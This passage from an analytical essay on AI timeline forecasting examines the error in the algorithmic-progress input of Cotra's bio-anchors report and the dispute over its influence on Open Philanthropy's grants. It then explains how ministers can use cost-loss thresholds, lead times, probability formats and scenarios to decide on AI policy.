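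Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and the target at about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute multiplies by *g* each year, closing that gap takes 12 ÷ log₁₀ *g* years.

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth that Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| The same, with algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
| All trends corrected | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

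Cotra's median was later than the first row implies, partly because she expected spending growth to slow after an initial surge. The simplified calculation still shows that one input accounts for most of the error. As with time horizons, the target matters much less. Raising it tenfold adds less than two years, even at the slowest of these rates.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress had weak evidence behind it, as she disclosed: "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was a paper on six image-recognition models, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two to three years because she expected progress to be slower on transformative AI than on a narrow test. The true halving time is less than eight months. Using the paper's figure unchanged would have removed less than half of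 the error in her estimate.

Hayek's argument predicts this pattern well, since the forecast was accurate about money and chips but not about ideas. Saltelli's argument does too. The blogger nostalgebraist had pointed out that the report was less complex than it seemed and depended on a few inputs, mentioning algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Yudkowsky had also come close to identifying the fault. He objected that, at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, researchers using the methods of 2006 with 50 times the computing power should have been able to match any AI of 2021, which he thought plainly false. Romer's charge fits badly, because Cotra said openly which parts of the report were weak.

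Alexander concludes that the framework was sound and that the date was wrong because of one input. With the corrected trends, Davidson's version gives 2030. This defence depends on the assumption that Cotra would have accepted such an early date if the calculation had produced it. She might instead have looked harder for reasons to adjust the other inputs, as people do when a result surprises them, and no later check can rule that out.

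*Contra Alexander's half-defence* is harsher. Alexander argued that the implausibly high and low anchors cancel out, leaving an answer close to the one the most plausible anchor gives. The essay compares this to an economist's growth forecast that gives weight to both the Second Coming and the arrival of helpful aliens. The average might look sensible, but a prime minister would have good reason to distrust the economist's other figures.

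### Did the report shape what Open Philanthropy funded?

The dispute resumed in December 2025, when Yudkowsky alleged in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that the foundation's long timelines and low estimates of risk had controlled its grants and crowded out better views. He recalled staff telling him that MIRI's chances of funding would depend on the outlook represented by Cotra's report. He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines had real power over funding before ChatGPT came out in 2022.

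Some replies concerned what people had believed. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had collected AGI forecasts from eight people there in 2017. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the group's median was 2034. This is good evidence against Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford, but it provides little evidence about a foundation in California.

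A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* had the impression that most of the foundation's AI safety funding had gone to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described, because many staff thought they could do more good there. If so, the median in the report mattered less to the foundation's grants than the early part of the distribution. Yudkowsky replied that grant-makers who think a danger is remote tend to pay for papers that do harm. Both sides relied heavily on memory, and Yudkowsky had once sought the foundation's money. Classifying the grants by the timeline each one assumed would provide better evidence.

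Matthew Barnett, another participant, questioned whether the 2050 date was wrong. Cotra had forecast software capable of producing economic growth of 20% to 30% a year, a far higher standard than most definitions of AGI, and Barnett's median for it was around 2045. Although the forecast's inputs have failed a test, it is too early to test the date.

### Is a forecast evidence?

Some critics say that short timelines lack the kind of evidence that evidence-based policy requires, which is good studies that have survived scrutiny and replication. They compare timeline models to the forecasts that politicians commission for a new railway, where supporters and opponents can each justify their position by changing the assumed number of passengers. They also object to treating evidence about one thing, such as coding tests, as evidence about another, such as office work in general.

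Defenders of such estimates usually answer, as they do for extinction probabilities, that refusing to estimate is also a judgement. Critics reply, with good reason, that a foundation or ministry can spend the money it withholds from AI policy on malaria nets or lead removal, where trials have measured the benefits. The choice is then between a well-tested use of money and a speculative one.

Strong evidence that one project does good is not strong evidence that it does more good than another. Statisticians handle such comparisons by shrinking uncertain estimates towards the average for projects of that kind. Suppose the true benefits of projects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and an analyst's estimate has an error with a standard deviation of *s*. If both follow bell curves, the best guess of the true benefit is the estimate divided by 1 + *s*². An estimate with *s* = 1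 keeps half its value, and one with *s* = 10 keeps about 1%, so the less certain estimate would have to be about 50 times as large for its project to rank higher. Many advocates of AI safety spending do not make this adjustment. It penalises speculative projects heavily but does not rule them out in advance.

People who refuse to give a date often assume, without noticing, that uncertainty makes AGI more distant. In an example from Yudkowsky's dialogue, a forecast with a median 50,000 years away implies only a 1.4% chance of AGI in the next thousand years, if the chance is the same every year, even though the forecast may look extremely modest. Alexander makes a similar complaint about critics who find a flaw in a forecast and conclude that life will go on as normal. Correcting the flaws in Cotra's model, for example, made its date earlier.

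Declining to publish a number can be reasonable. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's half-defence* once had to estimate the future market for carbon-fibre car parts, and found that reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. The commenter's report explained this and set out what to do in each case. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to extinction probabilities is compatible with the same approach.

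### Who gains from the forecast?

Critics also question forecasters' motives. Marcus called work like *AI 2027* "practically marketing materials for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic", because investors give more money to companies that seem close to AGI. Whatley and Agar (2025) argue more broadly in UnHerd that modern societies suffer from "horizon bias", a tendency to think technological breakthroughs are nearer than they are, and that professional futurists profit by making opinions look like knowledge. When they asked one forecasting firm for its earlier publications, a spokesperson replied that the firm no longer kept them.

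The argument from interest is strongest when companies supply the forecast themselves, as with the chief executives' remarks behind Ursula von der Leyen's 2025 budget speech. It is weaker against outsiders, whose forecasts can help a company raise money without their intending it. *AI 2027* also describes the companies' product killing nearly everyone, which might encourage regulation as well as investment. The argument fits Cotra's report least well, because no company would attract investors with a date of 2050.

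Interests can also favour low numbers. Anthropic described its research speed-up as "not yet" twofold, which kept the company below its own threshold. Sceptics have interests too, since a writer known for predicting that AI will fail loses standing if it succeeds. These interests are only a reason to check the inputs more carefully.

### Tests for a forecast and for its critics

**Does the conclusion hold under a different form of model?** Cotra's date hardly moves if all the anchors but the most plausible are removed, but this is limited evidence of robustness because every version uses the same equation. When Davidson changed the form by letting AI speed up AI research, the median moved from 2053 to 2043. A sceptic who expects progress to stop because language models have some basic flaw should likewise ask whether that conclusion would hold if companies combined those models with other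 methods.

One test of whether a quantified claim about AI is scientism is whether any result could have counted against it. Parts of Cotra's report pass easily. She forecast that a training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, which could be checked against actual spending. Superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million, a figure that a LessWrong commenter called a massive underestimate. Other parts of the report fail. David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, pointed out that Cotra based her estimate of AI's efficiency relative to the brain's partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, whatever had happened in AI.

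Marcus's statement that AGI will not arrive before January 2029 is testable, provided he says in advance what would count as AGI. The claim of "horizon bias" is also testable. Forecasters in the 2021 benchmark contest expected far less progress in mathematics than AI made, which is evidence against it.

**Is the forecast more precise than its evidence?** Cotra usually rounded her median to "about 2050", which was sensible because her inputs were too rough to support a figure as exact as "2052". A forecast can also be too precise if its range is too narrow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought hers was, because she gave single values to trends that were themselves uncertain. A flat denial like Marcus's amounts to a probability of zero, which is more exact than any evidence about AI can support.

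**Who chose the inputs, and had they seen the answer?** Cotra chose most of her inputs, but she published the code and let other people enter their own values, so a critic could replace the figure for algorithms without rebuilding the model. It is better still if people set the inputs before they know what date will result. A sceptic's most important input is often the definition of the milestone. Someone who requires AI to produce 20% economic growth can expect a late date even if AI soon outperforms most professionals.

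**Would the author bet on it?** Yudkowsky says he avoids naming years, but in 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by January 2030. Because Yudkowsky could not collect if he won, Caplan paid him up front, and Yudkowsky owes Caplan a larger sum if the world survives. In 2022 Marcus publicly offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029. An offer to bet shows that forecasters believe their figures and lets a rival profit if they are wrong. It does not help in judging a model whose author has already said which figure not to trust, as Cotra did on algorithms.

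## How should forecasts be given to people who must decide?

Even a rigorous forecast can leave a minister unsure whether to approve a measure, because the decision also depends on what the measure costs, what it would prevent and when it would start to work. Those facts determine which probability the forecaster should supply and how precise it has to be.

### When a probability is high enough

Meteorologists have studied a simple rule for such decisions since the 1960s. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, explain it with the example of an organiser who can cancel an event. Cancelling costs *C* whatever the weather. Going ahead costs nothing in good weather and *L* in bad weather, so if *p* is the chance of bad weather, the expected loss from going ahead is *p* × *L*. Cancelling is better when that exceeds *C*, which means:

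*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose a safety measure costs £2 billion and would prevent a loss of £40 billion if an AI milestone arrives early. The government should act if the chance of early arrival is above 5%, so a forecaster who puts it at 10% and one who puts it at 50% should both recommend the measure. If the measure costs £10 billion, the threshold rises to 25%, and only the second forecaster should recommend it. As with the estimates of extinction risk, the forecasters' disagreement matters only for the more expensive measure, where it may be worth paying for a better forecast.

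Few measures prevent the whole loss. If the £2 billion measure prevented only half of it, the probability needed to justify the measure would double to 10%, which is the more sceptical forecaster's estimate. An official therefore needs estimates of both the measure's effect and AI's arrival. Sarma and colleagues think officials have underused forecasts partly because forecasts seldom show how a decision would change the outcome.

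The rule also minimises the average loss, but a government may care more about limiting extreme losses. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, modelled a month of warnings about a rare hazard. The average loss was lowest when forecasters gave false alarms on 8% of the harmless days, but the loss in a very bad month was lowest at 23%. A government that mainly fears catastrophe should therefore act at a probability somewhat below *C* / *L*. But Roulston and Smith (2004) found that if false alarms make people ignore later warnings, the best threshold is above *C* / *L*.

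Both considerations apply to AI, since a catastrophe might be irreversible and every predicted date that passes without the predicted event gives people a reason to dismiss the next one. But both models describe warnings that forecasters issue repeatedly, so they are little help in deciding how far to move the threshold for something that happens once.

### Lead time and the value of waiting

The probability in the rule has to cover the period in which the measure would work. A hypothetical inspectorate costs £10 billion, takes three years to build and becomes obsolete at the end of 2034. If work starts in January 2027, the inspectorate covers 2030 to 2034. The invented distribution used earlier gives the milestone a 14% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 20% chance of arriving between 2031 and 2034, so the chance that it arrives in the period covered is 34%, which is above the 25% line.

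If work starts a year later, the inspectorate covers only 2031 to 2034. The chance that it helps falls to 20%, or 23% once the minister knows that the milestone did not arrive in 2027. Both figures are below the line, so a minister who waited for clearer evidence would find the inspectorate no longer worth building, even if the forecast had not changed.

In other cases waiting is the better choice. Jewson and colleagues extend the rule to an organiser who can cancel cheaply on Thursday or wait for Friday's better forecast and pay more. In an AI version, a measure that would prevent a £40 billion loss costs £10 billion now and £14 billion next year. The chance of the loss is 30%, so the simple rule favours acting now. But next year's forecast may be very different:

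| Next year's forecast | Chance of that forecast | Best response then | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | Act | £14 billion |
| 10% | 60% | Do nothing | £4 billion |

The average cost of waiting is £8 billion, so the government should wait. If acting next year cost £20 billion, the average would rise to £10.4 billion, and the government should act now. New information is valuable here only if it could change the decision. If next year's forecast could only be 28% or 32%, the government should also act now, because neither figure would justify spending £14 billion then, and waiting would mean an expected loss of £12 billion.

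Unlike Saturday's weather, AI could arrive during the wait. A 5% chance of that would raise the average cost of waiting in the table from £8 billion to £9.6 billion and remove most of the advantage.

Some decisions can be made in stages. Jewson and colleagues mention a sea wall that a local government builds now and improves later if the projections worsen, though this would probably cost more in total. Similarly, a government could pass the law for an AI inspectorate and hire a small staff, then expand the staff if the forecast dates move earlier.

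### The same forecast in five formats

A forecaster could present the invented distribution to a minister in any of these ways.

| Format | What the minister would read | Enough to apply the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| One date | "Around 2030" | No |
| Range | "80% likely to fall between late 2027 and some time after 2044" | Only if an end of the range matches the deadline |
| Full distribution | A probability for each year or group of years | Yes, for any deadline |
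| Probability and confidence | "40% before 2030, with low confidence because the data are thin" | Yes, for one deadline |
| Scenario | "In March 2029 a company hands all its coding to AI" | Not without a probability |

A single date for the arrival of an AI capability is easy to remember but hides the chance that it will arrive earlier. A range shows some of this uncertainty, although readers often overlook how wide it is. The full distribution gives the whole forecast, but a busy reader may not know which part of it matters. If the forecaster knows a minister's deadline, they can give the probability that the capability will arrive by then, so the minister doesn't have to find it in the distribution.

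### The case for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that most people should have "broad" timelines, with the probability spread over decades, rather than short or long ones. He thinks informed people disagree too much for anyone to be reasonably confident that the others are wrong. Even forecasters known for early dates have wide distributions. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's own interval for transformative AI runs from three years to a hundred years away, with a median of 2038.

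Ord also restated Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term, with a 28% chance in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% after that. This is a good format for politicians because it has only four numbers, and each refers to a period in which different people may be in power.

Ord warns officials against picking whichever credible date suits them. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year should not act as if it won't. Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because it may last until the forecast events happen. Slow projects can still be worthwhile. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI arriving sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. The same reasoning applies to training a generation of inspectors.

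One participant in the discussion of Ord's argument agreed that timelines were uncertain but thought most people should still concentrate on early dates. The participant's reasons were that early arrival is more dangerous and that preparations for it tend to remain useful if AI comes later, while preparations for late arrival are less often useful if AI comes early. The participant put the chance of full automation of AI research within five years at 50%. Ord's figure of about 20% is for a different milestone, but if both figures applied to the measures above, he and the participant would agree on the £2 billion measure and disagree on the £10 billion one.

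A broad distribution also depends on whose views go into it, and the groups researchers have surveyed give forecasts that are decades apart. Including more sceptics widens the range, but whether that makes it more accurate depends on how much they know.

Participants also discussed how to explain such a distribution to people who don't think in statistics. Ord suggested telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Another participant preferred to give the dates by which the forecaster sees a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of it arriving, much as American universities publish the range of their students' test scores. In the invented distribution, these dates are the end of 2028, 2030 and early 2035. A third participant thought three numbers would confuse more than nine in ten of the people they knew. Ord's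 version is easier to repeat, but "can't rule out" could mean a 2% chance, which is too low to justify even the £2 billion measure, or a 30% chance, which is high enough to justify the £10 billion one.

### Likelihood and confidence in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has tried to fix the meaning of words that express probability. On its likelihood scale, "very likely" means a chance above 90% and "unlikely" means one below 33%. *Uncertainty* (2022), a Cambridge University Press chapter on the IPCC's language, explains that the IPCC also has a confidence scale, which rates the evidence and the agreement among experts.

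Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, tested the likelihood scale on sentences from an IPCC report. Readers estimated the probability that each phrase was meant to convey, with the official table in front of them. Only 27% of the British estimates and 25% of the Australian ones fell within the official range. Readers took the strong phrases to be milder than the IPCC intended. The researchers then redrew the ranges to fit how a separate group of Americans understood the words, and between 41% and 50% of the estimates fell within the new ranges.

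Institutions also define the same words differently. Ho and colleagues found that the American and British intelligence lists gave different ranges for every phrase. "Very likely" meant 80% to 95% on the American list and 75% to 85% on the British one.

The confidence scale has also had problems. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, describes criticism that authors had applied the framework inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear. The IPCC had not updated the framework since 2010. Readers may also confuse confidence with probability, as readers of American intelligence reports have done.

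AI forecasters can avoid some of this by giving the percentage every time and explaining their confidence in a sentence. They would help most by using that sentence to state how far the next forecast might move, for instance "40% now, but next year's figure could be anywhere from 20% to 65%". An official needs that information to decide whether to wait.

### Scenarios as tests of a policy

Governments have also turned to scenarios without probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers British departments five possible futures, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off", against which to test their plans. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios for the OECD in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They found too little evidence to dismiss any of the four.

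A set of scenarios keeps officials from fixing on one future, but the *C* / *L* rule requires a probability, and both groups chose not to give probabilities. An official who receives four scenarios may treat them as equally likely, although nobody has claimed that they are. Scenarios can also become outdated quickly. In the OECD's scenario in which progress stalls, AI in 2030 does tasks that take people hours, but by late 2026 AI could already do software tasks that take people about a week. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, recommends combining scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections.

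The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) proposes that anyone who recommends a policy try to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. This use of scenarios does not depend on their probability, because the attempt to write one may expose a gap in the policy. For example, retraining helped after earlier waves of automation, but someone who writes about office workers moving into manual jobs has to ask how soon AI-designed robots will do those jobs too. When the group wrote a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause, it realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist, so it went back and added a crash programme to develop it.

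The group acknowledges that a policy that passes this test may still be a bad one. A scenario also takes longer to read than a list of principles, and its writer may become more confident while skipping over the parts that remain unclear. The greatest risk is that a vivid story seems more likely than it is, because people tend to judge events more probable when they can easily imagine them. If a story has ten independent steps, each 80% likely, the chance that all of it comes true is only 11%. The group therefore writes several scenarios and looks for policies that would work in many of them.

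In comments on the AI Futures Project's proposal, one reader accused Kokotajlo of having told everyone that there was a year left, or maybe two, and he had to repeat that his team's medians were later than 2027. Another reader pointed out that scenarios rest on unstated assumptions about who has the authority to pause development or enforce an agreement. A policy may therefore work in a scenario just because the writer gave someone a power that nobody has.

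### Policies that depend on the date

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on timelines. Some are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Others depend on timing, since strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if transformative AI is expected soon, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs only if it isn't. Even waiting requires preparation, because officials can respond to job losses only if they already have the necessary laws, money and staff, which take years to put in place.

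Sarma and colleagues argue that preparing for the earliest date can do harm if it proves unnecessary, because early regulation can favour large companies over new ones, restrict open models and discourage an unknowable amount of research. These harms should be counted in *C*. If the £2 billion measure also caused £8 billion of damage to innovation, the probability needed to justify it would rise from 5% to 25%.

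Policies that suit every timeline may be too weak if the short timelines are right. Suppose a testing team costs £1 billion and prevents £4 billion of the £40 billion loss. It may be well worth having, especially if it is useful in other ways, but £36 billion of the loss remains. If the £10 billion measure would prevent the rest, it is still worthwhile at probabilities above 28%, so the forecasters at 10% and 50% still disagree about it. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready in time under the shortest timelines. They conclude that governments should start at once and favour whatever they can do quickly. But measures that can be introduced quickly may still be too weak. A testing team, for example, can identify a dangerous model without having any power to stop its release.

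### Advice for an official with fifteen minutes

The Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, describes the typical reader of policy advice as an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. In February 2026 it opened a competition to write for that reader. Entrants chose one of five forecasts about the next 18 to 24 months, on subjects such as autonomous weapons, jobs in British finance and a possible crash in AI markets. They could dispute the forecast if they gave reasons. They then filled in a template of a few pages with up to three options for a political leader, the costs and risks of each, and a recommendation. Doing nothing could be one of the options.

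The competition drew 29 entries, including advice to India on a collapse in the market for AI chips. Its organiser thinks that most AI safety work only raises issues and leaves officials to turn them into options. He also thinks that outsiders should write the options themselves or even draft the law. He describes policy advice as two predictions, what will happen and how an intervention would change it. The *C* / *L* rule needs both of these and the cost.

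The organiser's view rests on his own experience of government. Judges graded the entries, but the competition did not test whether ministers make better decisions with such briefs. A brief of a few pages also has little room to explain how the forecast could be wrong. An outsider who drafts the options influences which ones the minister considers.

A one-paragraph brief on the imaginary inspectorate could still cover the essentials. It would give the £10 billion cost and explain that the inspectorate is worth building if the milestone has more than a 25% chance of arriving between 2030 and 2034. It would also include the central forecast of 34%, the range of other forecasters' estimates, and the drop in the central forecast to 20% if the government starts a year later. A minister who distrusts the 34% could substitute another figure and see whether the decision changes. Ideally, the minister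 would first take the two-minute training that made officials less overconfident.
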